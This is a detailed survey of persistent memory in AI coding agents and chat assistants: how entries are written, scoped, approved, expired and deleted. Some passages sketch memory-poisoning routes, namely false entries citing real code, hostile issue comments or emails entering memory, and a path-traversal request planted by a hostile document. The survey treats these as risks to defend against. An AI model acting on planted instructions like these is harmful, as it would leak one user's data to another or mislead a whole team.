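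The January system loaded the most recent facts, so several minor new facts could displace an older, more important one. GitHub was planning a search tool and weighted ranking. By 18 November, Microsoft described the agent in VS Code as recalling relevant facts and preferences when a session starts, but did not explain how the agent selects them.

Suppose a developer moves the API documentation to a new folder on an experimental branch. The third citation in GitHub's example now points to a file that doesn't exist on that branch, so an agent that checks the citation there should reject the entry and may store a corrected one. Copilot keeps one set of facts for the whole repository, so the corrected entry then fails the same check on a colleague's branch, where the file hasn't moved. The check should prevent either agent from acting on the wrong path, but agents on two long-lived branches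 could keep replacing each other's facts.

This check works well against outdated facts, because the cited lines will usually have changed too. It also works well against crude false entries like those GitHub planted in its own tests, which cited irrelevant or missing code. It is weaker against a wrong rule that cites real lines, like the one about the two time limits, because the agent finds the code that the entry led it to expect.

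GitHub stores preferences with citations too. These may include direct quotes from the user, but a quote shows only that the user once wrote those words. If someone types "skip the tests, I'm in a hurry", Copilot has to judge whether this is a habit and, in a later session, whether it still applies. GitHub says Copilot uses its "best judgment" for the second step. The same kind of judgment produced the entry, so the only independent check is for the user to review the list in their settings.

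### Expiry, votes and requests to forget

Copilot deletes any fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days. Successful validation and use can restart the period. This removes most clutter automatically, but it also removes knowledge that a team needs only occasionally. A fact about a quarterly release procedure would normally expire before the next release.

In January, an agent that confirmed a useful memory stored it again to refresh its date. In the November version for VS Code, the agent can upvote the memory instead of storing a duplicate. It can also downvote an outdated memory and store a replacement.

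When a user asks Copilot to forget something, the agent downvotes the memory and directs the user to the settings page for deleting it. The memory stays in the store after the downvote, which users may not realize. Microsoft doesn't explain how much a downvote reduces the chance that a memory returns, so deleting it in the settings is safer for anything sensitive stored by mistake.

Deleting a repository fact removes it for everyone and requires administration access to the repository. Viewing the list of stored facts requires the same access. A developer with ordinary write access can therefore cause Copilot to store a fact for the whole team and then have to ask an administrator to remove it.

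Repository administrators can also turn memory off for the repository. Copilot then stops storing and reading facts there, but keeps the existing ones. Users' preferences continue to work. In the command-line tool, a user can turn memory off with `/memory off`, and the choice persists across sessions.

### Defaults and administrators' powers

Copilot Memory is on by default for individual subscribers, who can disable it. On the Business and Enterprise plans, which organisations buy for their staff, it is off until an administrator enables it, according to GitHub's *Managing Copilot Memory for an organization or enterprise*. It is then on for every member with a licence, but members can opt out.

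User preferences reached Copilot Business and Enterprise on 2 June 2026. *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026) explains that GitHub placed them under the existing policy, so organisations that had already enabled Copilot Memory got them automatically. Those organisations had agreed to a store of facts about their code and now also had one for their developers' working habits.

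On company plans, administrators can view preferences created under the organisation's licence, export them as a file and delete them, for one person or for everyone. GitHub omits this when it describes the permission prompt, saying that a preference is visible only to the user. A preference's citations may quote the user, so an export could include remarks that a developer typed to the agent and assumed were private.

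The audit log records when an administrator exports or deletes memories and when a user opts out. GitHub doesn't list the creation of a memory among these events. An investigator looking for the session that produced a false fact would probably have to start from the fact's citations.

GitHub attaches each preference to a billing entity, the organisation or enterprise that pays for the licence in use at the time. Copilot retrieves only the preferences that belong to the user's active billing entity, so it doesn't use preferences learned under one client's licence in sessions under another's. GitHub's *Managing Copilot Memory for your personal account* explains that a contractor with licences from two clients has to select a default before Copilot will generate any preferences. If either client has left memory off, Copilot won't use memory for that contractor at all. Codex separates clients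 less strictly, since it puts both clients' material in a single folder.

### VS Code: cloud memory, local files and a file in the repository

How VS Code handles a memory depends on which harness runs the session. The Copilot harness uses the cloud store, which is on by default but works only if the user's GitHub account, any organisation policy and a setting in the editor all allow it. The policy that administrators use to block preview features in VS Code doesn't cover cloud memory.

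The older Local harness, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, keeps files on the user's machine:

| Folder | Where its contents apply | How they return |
|---|---|---|
| `/memories/` | Every workspace | The harness loads the first 200 lines at the start of each session |
| `/memories/repo/` | The current workspace | The agent checks its memory files for relevant information |
| `/memories/session/` | The current conversation | The agent consults them as it works |

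The agent can save notes as it works or when the user asks. It also chooses the folder, which sets the note's scope, so it can save an accurate note with the wrong scope. For example, a developer might say that routes in an old codebase follow a certain pattern. If the agent saves this under `/memories/`, the note will load in unrelated projects, and if it uses `/memories/session/`, the note will be gone the next day.

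Microsoft describes no approval step for these files. When the agent mentions a memory file in its reply, it links to the file so the user can read it. One command lists all the files and another clears them all, but to delete a single file the user has to ask the agent. Asking it to delete a cloud memory results only in a downvote.

Microsoft intends the local files for personal preferences and knowledge that the team hasn't yet reviewed. It advises developers to verify a note against the code once it proves stable, move it to the project's documentation or instruction files, and put the change through normal review. It also advises them to update or remove the local note afterwards so that the agent doesn't have two versions.

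An experimental option for the Copilot harness stores memories in the repository, in `.github/copilot-memories.jsonl`. The option is off by default, stores no user preferences and doesn't reuse the Local harness's files. Because the file is part of the working folder, a commit by the user or the agent can share it with the rest of the team.

GitHub's cloud-memory settings, organisation policies, and export and deletion controls don't apply to this file. A company could forbid Copilot Memory and still have developers whose agents save memories in its repositories. But a team that reviews every change will see each new memory as an added line, with its author and date in the version history. The team then has a better chance to reject an entry than it would with the cloud store, provided it reads the file as carefully as the code.

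### Visual Studio: a suggestion that the user files

Visual Studio, Microsoft's other development environment, has a feature called Copilot memories, which is separate from Copilot Memory. Houghton (2026) described it in *Copilot Memories* on 15 January, with the release of Visual Studio 2026 version 18.2.0.

A tool checks the user's prompts for corrections and for preferences about how the user or team works. If it detects one, Visual Studio shows a dialog at the end of Copilot's reply, where the user can accept or adjust the suggestion and choose where to save it. The choices are a personal file, `copilot-instructions.md`, in the user's home folder, and `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, which is under version control. Copilot merges the text into the chosen file, or creates the file if there isn't one.

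A background process can start the write, but a person approves the content and decides the scope. If the developer chooses the shared file, colleagues can review the text again before they merge it. The tool also draws on what the user typed, so a false statement on a web page or in someone else's pull request would normally get in only if the user believed it or pasted it into the prompt. However, each suggestion interrupts the user, and people who see many such dialogs tend to accept them without much thought.

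### Cursor: automatic memories and their untidy removal

The code editor Cursor had automatic memories in 2025. A second model monitored the user's conversations and extracted memories in the background, which Cursor's documentation called a sidecar approach. The main agent could also save a memory with a tool call, either at the user's request or when it detected important information. Cursor documented only project-scoped memories and was working on expanding the scope. The short description doesn't cover whether users had to confirm entries.

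Cursor removed its memories feature in November 2025, starting with version 2.1.17 according to a support reply in the forum thread *Memories not showing*. Users could export their memories to a file and move the text into rules, the standing instructions that people write for the agent. One user, who had added a memory each time the AI made a mistake, worried about losing a long list of them. The user recovered the list by installing an older version, exported it, and then concluded in *Are my memories gone?* (2025) that memories were hardly different from rule files.

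The removal was incomplete. In *Can't clear memories*, a user of version 2.2.44 reported that the agent still had access to 32 memories, although the screen for managing them was gone. Cursor's support first suggested asking the agent to delete them, but another user had tried this and the agent replied that the tool for updating memories wasn't available. The fix was to go back to version 2.0.77, delete the memories in its settings and then update again.

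Support gave a different account in January 2026, in the thread *Memory tool dissapeared*, about version 2.3.29. It said that only the interface had gone and that the agent could still add and delete memories on request. The user who started the thread had already found that it couldn't. The reports are consistent if Cursor had removed the write tool and the settings screen while the harness still loaded old entries. Affected users would then have had a store that still influenced their sessions but that they couldn't correct or empty.

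In March 2026, Cursor's *Automations* brought memory back in another part of the product. It introduced agents that run on a schedule or in response to events in services such as Slack and GitHub, with a memory tool for learning from past runs. A later release let users delete memory files in the interface, or prompt the automation to delete outdated ones when it runs. It also let comments on GitHub issues start an automation. Strangers can often comment on a public project's issues, and nobody may be watching when the agent reads a comment and selects what to save. It would take testing to find out whether hostile text could get into memory this way.

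Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, after SpaceX bought the company in August, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX's terminal tool, which now runs on Cursor's harness, has the same name. TecnoAndroid's *Grok Build, il nuovo nome di Cursor* (2026), a brief news report, says that the terminal tool now has memory between sessions, but does not describe the memory's scope or any approval step.

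### Windsurf and its successor, Devin Desktop

Windsurf became Devin Desktop on 2 June 2026 (Wu and Wang, *Devin Desktop and the multi-agent future of software engineering*, 2026). Its original agent, Cascade, has automatic memories, but the newer agent, Devin Local, does not.

Devin's *Memories & Rules* documented Cascade's memory system as of July 2026. Cascade saves a memory when it identifies something as useful or when the user asks for one. Memories are stored on the user's machine and are available only in the workspace where they were created. In later conversations there, Cascade retrieves the ones it selects as relevant. Users can open and edit memories from a menu. Claude Code's notes have similar scope and storage, but Claude Code loads an index at the start of every session, whereas Cascade loads only the memories it selects.

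For anything that Cascade has to reuse reliably, Devin recommended a rule or an AGENTS.md file. Workspace rules offer four ways of reaching the model:

- **Always on:** the full text is in the system prompt for every message.
- **Model decision:** the prompt contains only a description, and the agent opens the rule if the description seems relevant.
- **Glob:** the rule applies when the agent reads or edits a file that matches a pattern, such as `**/*.test.ts`.
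- **Manual:** the user types the rule's name.

An always-on rule takes up space in the context window with every message, while a model-decision rule has no effect if the agent never opens it. Devin limited each workspace rule to 12,000 characters and the user's global file to 6,000. Organisations could install system rules that ordinary users couldn't change.

Devin Local keeps no memories between sessions, according to Devin's *Controls* (October 2026). A migration wizard helps users move important memories to skills, which are folders of task instructions and any supporting files. This changes how the text is read back, because by default the model receives only a skill's name and description and reads the rest if it selects the skill. A one-line fact such as "the staging server restarts at noon" is a poor fit for a skill, because the agent may have no task that prompts it to open the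 folder.

By December 2026, Devin's documentation described Devin Local as the primary local agent, and new tabs opened with it unless the user had chosen another. At the start of each session, it loads rules from AGENTS.md, from a personal AGENTS.local.md that developers keep out of version control, and from rule files in the project or the user's home folder. Devin also imports old Windsurf rule files by default, so instructions written for the earlier agent can still affect the new one.

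Devin Local edits a file only after the user approves the change, unless it is in a mode that bypasses permissions. When a user asks it to add a line to AGENTS.md so that it remembers something, this approval also confirms the memory. Cascade's documentation doesn't mention a confirmation step for its automatic memories.

### One fact in four tools

Suppose a developer runs the API tests in a GitHub repository and they fail because they can't connect to Redis, a fast data store. The developer starts Redis on their own machine, sees the tests pass, and types "remember that the API tests need a local Redis instance". The table shows what happens to this request in four memory stores, assuming the developer can write to the repository and has turned on Codex's memories.

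| Tool | Where the fact lands | Who is asked | Who else sees it | When it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto memory for this repository, on this machine | Probably nobody; a notice gives a count | Nobody | The index loads in the next session; the agent opens the note if it needs it |
| Codex | The user's single memory folder, if the extraction model keeps it | Nobody, for this entry | Nobody | After the thread has been idle and the background job has run, often the next day |
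| Copilot Memory | GitHub's servers, as a repository fact | The developer, if the session shows the permission prompt | Everyone with Copilot Memory in the repository | From the next session, if Copilot selects it and the cited code supports it |
| VS Code local files | `/memories/repo/` on this machine, if the agent picks the right scope | Microsoft describes no approval step | Nobody | When the agent checks its memory files |

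Only Copilot's memory helps a colleague who runs the tests the next morning. With the other three tools, the colleague's agent hits the same failure and has to work out the cause again. However, if the failure had nothing to do with Redis, Copilot's memory misleads the whole team.

The result could be different if the developer had said nothing and left the agent to decide. Claude Code skips facts that it can work out from the codebase, so it may save nothing if a test configuration file names the Redis address. Copilot's agent could store the fact more easily in that case, because it can cite the line in the file. If the requirement appears nowhere in the code, Claude Code has a good reason to save it, but Copilot's agent has little to cite and a later agent has little to check. Codex's extraction model receives a filtered record of the conversation and could keep the fact in either case.

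Three months later, the team replaces Redis in its tests with a simulated version. If the fact in Copilot Memory hasn't already expired, an agent using it opens the cited line, finds that the line has changed and should discard the fact. Claude Code's note and the VS Code file stay unchanged until the agent or the developer corrects them. Codex might drop its memory if it hasn't been used, but if the agent has been starting Redis before every test run, frequent use will have kept the memory near the top of the ranking.

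The developer could avoid most of these differences by asking the agent to add the sentence to the repository's AGENTS.md. Codex and Devin Local read that file, and so does Claude Code by default if the developer has no CLAUDE.md in the project. After a commit, colleagues who use any of the three tools would get the instruction, and whoever replaced Redis could update it in the same pull request.

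## Documentation of memory in chat assistants: ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep memory on their makers' servers, and users have no file where they can put an important fact and review every change to it, as a development team can. Most of the memory is about the user, such as their job, family, tastes and plans. During 2026, ChatGPT replaced its list of separate entries with a summary that a background process keeps rewriting, while Claude's chat apps replaced a daily summary with separate topics. The chat apps' memory is separate from Claude Code's.

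### ChatGPT: saved memories and improved memory

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that users could tell ChatGPT to remember something specific or let it pick up details itself, and that ChatGPT saved both as entries in a list. In September 2024, after feedback from the test, OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice, which appeared when ChatGPT wrote to the list and let users open it. From April 2025, ChatGPT also drew directly on past conversations, including remarks it had never saved as entries.

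OpenAI announced ChatGPT's current memory system in *Dreaming* on 4 June 2026. Dreaming is OpenAI's name for a background process that synthesises what ChatGPT knows about the user from many conversations. The 2025 version supplemented the list of saved memories, and OpenAI says it was never sufficient alone. The 2026 version underlies what OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (as of late October 2026) calls "improved memory". The page calls the older list "legacy saved memories". Users can switch between the two in the settings where both are available.

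ChatGPT writes a saved memory during a conversation, either when the user asks for it or when the model identifies a detail as useful. In June 2026, OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* still defined saved memories as details the user had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The October definition also includes details that ChatGPT saves without being asked. That is more accurate if, as Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* reports, users in one study had requested only about 4% of their entries.

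Improved memory can be updated simply because time has passed, without a request or a particular moment in a conversation to trigger the write. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is going to Singapore in July. After the trip, dreaming revises the memory to say that the user went there in July 2026.

Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT's memory may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance the user writes), files in the user's ChatGPT library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Connecting Gmail lets more people supply text, because anyone with the user's address can send an email. It would take testing to establish whether a stranger's email can affect what ChatGPT remembers, and not just the reply that used it.

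### Who confirms a ChatGPT memory

ChatGPT doesn't ask for the user's approval in either system. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT tells the user when it saves or updates an entry in the saved memories list. For improved memory, users can instead review what is remembered later, on a page called the memory summary. There they can type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or choose "Don't mention this again".

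OpenAI calls the memory summary a high-level view and says it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A user who reads the whole summary may therefore not have seen everything ChatGPT might use. Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the model selects what to include in that answer too.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. This should make such writes rarer but does not block them, and OpenAI warns on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

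### Where a ChatGPT memory applies

Memory normally covers the whole account. A remark about a nut allergy in a chat about restaurants can affect a chat about birthday cakes a month later. Each account has its own memory, even when one person is signed in to two accounts on the same phone.

A project in ChatGPT groups related chats, files and instructions. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* (October 2026) describes two memory settings. One of them, default memory, works differently depending on the plan. On most plans, including Business, chats in the project can draw on conversations outside it, and vice versa. On Enterprise and Edu, chats in the project can use the user's saved memories, but chats inside and outside the project can't draw on each other.

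On every plan, project-only memory prevents a project's chats from using saved memories or outside conversations, and prevents chats elsewhere from using anything in the project. A consultant could use it to keep one client's plans out of another client's work. When OpenAI introduced the setting in August 2025, Willison, in *ChatGPT release notes*, called it the memory feature they had most wanted. They had earlier asked for control over which old conversations ChatGPT considers.

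According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users have been able to change the memory setting on an existing project since 14 August 2026. Switching to project-only memory also removes the project's information from the memory used elsewhere, though this may take a few hours. There is no global switch, so a user who wants every project isolated has to set each one separately.

A project becomes project-only when the user shares it, and stays so even if the owner later removes everyone else. This protects each member's private memory from the others, but members can still add text that shapes the replies other members get. ChatGPT can draw on all the chats in a shared project, and even members with the lower of the two access levels can start new ones. On personal plans, the owner can open the project to any ChatGPT user who has the link, and anyone who joins can add text in the same way.

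Project memory also has no list of entries to inspect. To stop ChatGPT from using a conversation, someone has to delete the chat or move it out of the project. Members can delete the chats they own, so a member who finds a mistake in a colleague's chat will probably have to ask the colleague to remove the chat.

The type of chat also matters:

| Type of chat | Can use existing account memory | Can add to memory used in other chats |
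|---|---|---|
| Regular chat, memory on | Yes | Yes |
| Chat in a project-only project | No | Only within the project |
| Temporary chat, personalised | Yes | No, unless the user saves it |
| Temporary chat, unpersonalised | No | No, unless the user saves it |
| Locked chat | Yes | Not from messages sent while it is locked |

In 2024, ChatGPT's temporary chats did not use memory. In August 2026 OpenAI added a personalised version and kept the unpersonalised one as the default, but by October the Projects page listed the personalised version as the default. A user who learned the old rule could therefore open a temporary chat and get replies based on years of remembered details. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* (November 2026) adds that saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, even if it began unpersonalised. Its contents can then be added to memory like those of any other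 regular chat.

Locked chats, introduced on 20 October 2026, hide a conversation behind a PIN or the device's authentication. Locking a chat doesn't remove what ChatGPT had already learned from it, and ChatGPT may use the whole chat if the user permanently unlocks it. Locked chats remain in the message logs that an organisation's compliance staff can obtain, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

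Workspace owners and administrators can manage members' memory settings. In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces for regulated industries, improved memory is off by default. Administrators can turn it on, but OpenAI's contract for handling patient data doesn't cover it, even in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter patient data while using it.

### How ChatGPT reads memory back

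ChatGPT searches a user's history only when remembered context is likely to improve the reply. It then adds relevant information to the new conversation, much as it does with custom instructions. OpenAI doesn't specify how the system determines relevance. ChatGPT may also use a remembered detail, such as a location or a diet, to word a web search, so a memory could reach a search service without appearing in the reply.

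ChatGPT may show a display called Sources below a reply that used personal context. It can list past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and emails, and the user can open each one or mark it as irrelevant. Most coding tools don't link a particular reply to the text behind it in this way. OpenAI says that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response, so memory may have influenced a reply even if no source is listed.

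### Deleting something from ChatGPT's memory

The same fact can be in a chat, a saved memory, the summary, a file and an email. Each control deals with some of these:

| What the user does | What changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The conversation goes | A saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using the entry | The chat where the user mentioned the fact; logs for up to 30 days |
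| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information shown in the summary goes and memory turns off | Past chats |
| Turns off use of chat history | What ChatGPT learned from past chats goes within 30 days | The chats themselves and saved memories |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses access to the app | Conversations that already used its content |

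"Don't mention this again" is the control most likely to mislead, because it limits what ChatGPT reads back but leaves the original conversations untouched. A user who selects it for a divorce, for example, will see fewer references to the divorce and may think that ChatGPT has forgotten it.

To remove a fact completely, a user has to search every place on OpenAI's list, including archived chats. Turning memory off doesn't remove the fact. If the user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from old chats still in the history. Even while memory is off, OpenAI may use limited context from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

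### Claude's chat apps: topics saved during the chat

Anthropic introduced memory to the Claude app for Team and Enterprise customers in September 2025 (*Bringing memory to teams at work*). In the first design, Claude combined summaries of the user's conversations into a synthesis, which it updated every 24 hours and supplied to each new chat outside a project. By 31 August 2026 Anthropic had moved most users to a new design, and by November only a few organisations still had the old one.

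Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* (copy of 23 November 2026) describes the new design. Claude saves individual topics during the conversation, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take account of it in the next chat. Claude decides what to save, but the user can also say "remember this". Typical topics are the user's role and projects, the people and places in their life, and how they like to work.

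Claude remembers ordinary topics without asking the user to confirm them. Anthropic says that the settings list everything Claude remembers, and the user can open, edit or delete each topic or tell Claude in a chat what to change. OpenAI does not make the same claim of completeness about ChatGPT's memory summary.

Claude doesn't save sensitive topics, such as health, religion and politics, unless the user turns on a setting. The first time it declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice that offers the setting. Once the setting is on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves a sensitive topic. Older versions of the mobile app can't display this notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive topics on them. Among the stores covered so far, it is unusual for a write to depend on whether the tool can notify the user. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive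 items it has saved.

Some information stays out of Claude's memory even if the user asks Claude to save it, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Anthropic has also designed Claude to save nothing from a chat in which it has used bank accounts that the user linked through its Personal Finance feature. This rule is based on the source of the material, like the Codex setting that excludes threads with web content.

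### Projects and organisations in Claude

Claude's account memory covers chats outside projects and, when Cowork runs in the cloud, tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating longer work. Each project also has its own memory. In the copy of 31 August 2026, Anthropic described project memory as separate from other projects and from chats outside projects. By 23 November, a chat in a project could also use the account memory, and chats outside projects could use what Claude had saved in the project. To restore the full separation, the user has to turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page.

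Claude still doesn't read one project's memory from inside another, but information may pass between projects indirectly. Suppose a lawyer has a project for each client and asks for help with the week's schedule in an ordinary chat. Claude brings in a hearing date from one client's project. If it then saves the schedule as an account topic, it can read the schedule from inside another client's project. Each step is consistent with Anthropic's description, which doesn't show how often Claude would take them all.

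On Team and Enterprise plans, owners decide whether memory is available, and members decide whether to use it. Memory is on by default in most organisations created since 31 October 2026 and off by default in older ones. Owners can't view or edit a member's memories in the product, but standard exports of conversation history include memory entries, so an owner who exports the organisation's data probably receives them. The audit log records when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation, but not members' edits.

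In August, turning memory off for an organisation permanently deleted every member's entries. In November, turning it off left the entries in place, and Claude can use them again if an owner turns memory back on. Members can't view or delete their entries while memory is off.

### Chat search, incognito chats and import in Claude

Besides using memory, Claude can search past chats when users on paid plans ask it to. The search uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and places them in the context window before the model answers. The user sees the search as a tool call, and the reply links to the original chats. A search made inside a project covers only that project, while a search made elsewhere covers only chats outside projects.

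Claude has separate settings for memory and for searching past chats. A user can turn memory off for a single chat before sending the first message. Claude then uses no memory in that chat and saves none from it, but the chat stays in the history, and Claude can find it when searching from another conversation. Incognito chats stay out of the history, so these searches don't find them. On company plans, incognito chats still appear in the organisation's data exports.

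In the new design, deleting a conversation doesn't delete the topics that Claude saved from it, so users have to delete those separately. With the old daily summary, Claude removed deleted conversations from the synthesis within 24 hours. Some entries may be deleted automatically if a company sets its own retention period for chats. In Anthropic's newest version of the product, that period also applies to account memory, and Claude deletes entries that nobody has updated within it.

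An experimental feature imports memories from other assistants into Claude and exports Claude's own. An import can add many entries at once, including guesses that another company's model made about the user. Anthropic also used export and import when it changed the design of Claude's memory. Until 9 September 2026, users who thought Claude had forgotten something could export their old memory, paste it back and point out what was missing. Converting memory between a summary and topics could evidently lose facts.

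### Gemini: saved instructions, past chats and Google data

Gemini takes personal context from three places, each with its own write trigger. The simplest is saved info, which users write directly. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an older help page, describes how users can type a statement into the settings or ask Gemini in a chat to remember one, for example that they don't own a car.

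Gemini also learns from past chats, a layer Google calls Memory. It depends on the Keep Activity setting, which stores chats in the user's Google Account. The third source is data from other Google services, including Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, which users can connect through what Google calls Personal Intelligence. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* (copy of June 2026), Google uses this data to create insights about the user and the people in their life. With Photos, for instance, it can associate the user's face with locations and times to infer where they have been, without anyone having to write this down.

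Connecting apps to Gemini is optional, as Woodward (2026) explained in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* at the launch in January. Learning from past chats, however, has been on by default since Google announced it in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* in August 2025. According to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, it stays on even if the user answers "Not now" to the invitation to use Personal Intelligence. That answer declines only the connection to other apps, but a user could easily take it for a refusal of all personalisation.

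Until November 2026, Gemini users had few ways to review what it had learned about them. The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page That Lets Users See, Edit & Delete* reports that some had complained on Google's developer forum that they couldn't edit or delete single memories. Google has now begun to release a memory summary, in English, to paying users in the United States. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* reports that Gemini generates a bulleted list of the major details when the user opens the page. The user can rewrite or delete any line, or describe a change in words, and a history records the edits and their dates. Since Gemini composes the list on request and includes the major details, it is probably a partial view of the memory.

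Gemini's memory covers one personal Google Account across devices, and Google has been extending it to more parts of the product. Gemini Live, the spoken version, couldn't use saved info when Google wrote the older help page. By June 2026 it could use memories of past chats in English in the United States, which 9to5Google (2026) confirmed in a test. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence* (July 2026), the connected-app features were available to eligible adults in most of the world, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria, or on business or school accounts.

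Gemini users have two memory controls for a single conversation. Turning Personal Intelligence off keeps past chats, instructions and connected apps out of that chat, but according to Google's help page of March 2026, the chat still goes into the user's activity and can personalise later ones. The other control is a temporary chat, which Search Engine Journal reported that Gemini doesn't use for personalisation or training and keeps for up to 72 hours.

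For each prompt, Gemini determines whether instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. A reply that used saved info usually has the label "Your saved info" among its sources, but Google warns that Gemini sometimes shows this label by mistake. For connected apps, Google says Gemini will try to explain what it used, and suggests that users ask if it doesn't.

Turning Memory off stops Gemini from learning new things about the user but deletes nothing. To remove a fact that came from an email, the user has to delete every chat that contains it and also disconnect Gmail, because Gemini may still find the fact in whichever source remains. Deleting the email may take days to affect Gemini. By default, Google deletes Gemini activity, including chats, after 18 months.

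### When a list of entries becomes a profile

When a write adds a single entry to a list, the tool can show that entry to the user before or after the write, and the user can delete it later. A synthesised profile *P* changes in another way, roughly

*P′* = *F*(*P*, *H*, *t*)

where *H* is the material the process can draw on, such as chats, files and emails, and *t* is the date. The makers don't publish *F*, so this is only a sketch. But it shows why approval becomes difficult. One run of *F* can reword ten statements, merge two, drop one and infer another from five conversations, and there may be no single write to approve.

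This keeps the memory useful without upkeep. Entries in the old list went stale, and Thurrott quotes OpenAI's admission that they could contradict each other. Processing everything together can resolve such conflicts and capture details that people never think to save, like the model of their camera.

OpenAI measured the improvement with three kinds of test: whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, whether it follows their preferences, and whether its memory stays correct as time passes. In one example, a vegetarian asks for meal ideas and the test checks that the dishes are suitable. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the results:

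| OpenAI's test | 2025: saved memories with early dreaming | 2026: new dreaming system |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The largest gain is in accuracy over time, where a list is weakest, but about a quarter of the new system's answers on that test still fail. The three tests also don't measure errors that matter for consent, such as including something in the profile that the user wouldn't have wanted kept, or attributing someone else's circumstances to the user.

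Suppose a user asks for low-sugar recipes in January, compares blood glucose meters in February and asks about foot care in March, all for their mother. A list of saved memories might gain the entry "User has diabetes" in February. The user would see a notice, open the list and delete the entry. A background process might reach the same conclusion only after the third chat, while the user is doing something else. No message contains the claim, so the error has no obvious source, and deleting the February chat leaves two others that point to the same conclusion. The user finds the error only if the summary includes it or a later reply reveals it.

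Corrections to a profile are also less likely to last. When a user deletes an entry from a list, it stays deleted unless the tool writes it again. When a user corrects a profile, the chats that led to the mistaken inference remain, so the next run could infer the same thing. OpenAI lets users type corrections into the summary but doesn't explain how the process weighs a correction against the conversations that contradict it.

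A maker could give users back some control by showing what changed between two versions of a profile. Developers who use Anthropic's Dreams can already compare versions, while ChatGPT's users see only a current summary, not the full profile. But asking them to approve every small change would have the same drawback as Visual Studio's frequent dialogs.

Claude's switch from a summary to separate entries has drawbacks as well as benefits. Claude now saves each topic separately, so it can show a notice when it stores a sensitive one and list every topic for review. But the old summary handled deletion better because it changed when its source chats were deleted. How well a profile handles deletion depends on whether it is rebuilt from the remaining chats or revised from the previous version. Claude's topics are also broader than the one-line entries in ChatGPT's old list. Anthropic says a retention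 rule can remove parts of an entry and leave the rest, so a single topic can evidently contain several facts.

A list of saved memories is still the safer choice for facts that must persist. In June 2026, OpenAI advised users to put anything they always wanted ChatGPT to remember in saved memories, because what it learns from chat history can change. A severe allergy, for example, belongs there or in custom instructions, where the user writes the exact words.

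## Documentation and source code of memory tools, MCP memory servers and open-source agents

Developers can build memory into their own applications, and users can add a memory server to an existing assistant or install an open-source agent. Whoever writes or installs the software then makes choices such as whose notes share a store and whether anyone approves those notes. In finished products, OpenAI, Google or GitHub makes these choices for users.

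### Anthropic's memory tool: the developer's code carries out the commands

Anthropic offers a memory tool to developers who build on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool* (copy of 23 November 2026), the model can issue six commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `view` | Lists a folder or shows all or part of a file |
| `create` | Makes a new file |
| `str_replace` | Replaces or removes a passage in a file |
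| `insert` | Adds text at a given line |
| `delete` | Removes a file, or a folder and everything in it |
| `rename` | Renames or moves a file or folder |

Claude requests these operations, and the developer's application carries them out and returns the result as text. Claude's paths all begin with `/memories`, but the developer decides what that prefix maps to, such as a folder on disk or a set of database keys. A later conversation has the same memory only if the application offers the tool again and connects it to the same storage.

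Whenever a developer includes the memory tool, Anthropic's API adds a system prompt instruction for Claude to view the memory folder before doing anything else, record its progress, and assume that its context window might be reset at any moment. Most writes therefore follow from this standing instruction, which the developer can narrow by telling Claude to save only information on a certain topic. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude lists the folder, finds a file of service guidelines and another of refund policies, and opens the guidelines before drafting a reply.

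The developer has to keep each user's memories separate. Suppose a shop uses the memory tool in a support assistant for thousands of customers. Claude requests the same path, `/memories`, in every conversation, so the handler (the code that carries out the commands) has to choose the right folder from the customer's login. If all customers share one folder, an address that one customer gives could appear in another's chat. Anthropic's short sample for local storage passes a single folder, `./memory`, which suits a program with one user but wouldn't keep the shop's customers separate.

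The handler also has to check paths. Suppose it keeps customer 17's files in `/data/17/` and Claude requests `/memories/../18/notes.txt`, perhaps because a hostile document contained an instruction to do so. The path begins with the permitted prefix, but the two dots mean "the folder above", so the handler would open customer 18's notes. Anthropic advises developers to resolve each path to its final form before checking that it stays inside the memory folder. This shop has to check against the customer's own folder, because `/data/` also contains customer 18's notes.

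Anthropic leaves several other safeguards to developers, including limiting file size and deleting files that have not been opened for a long time. Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information to memory, but developers who need a stronger guarantee have to filter the text themselves before saving it.

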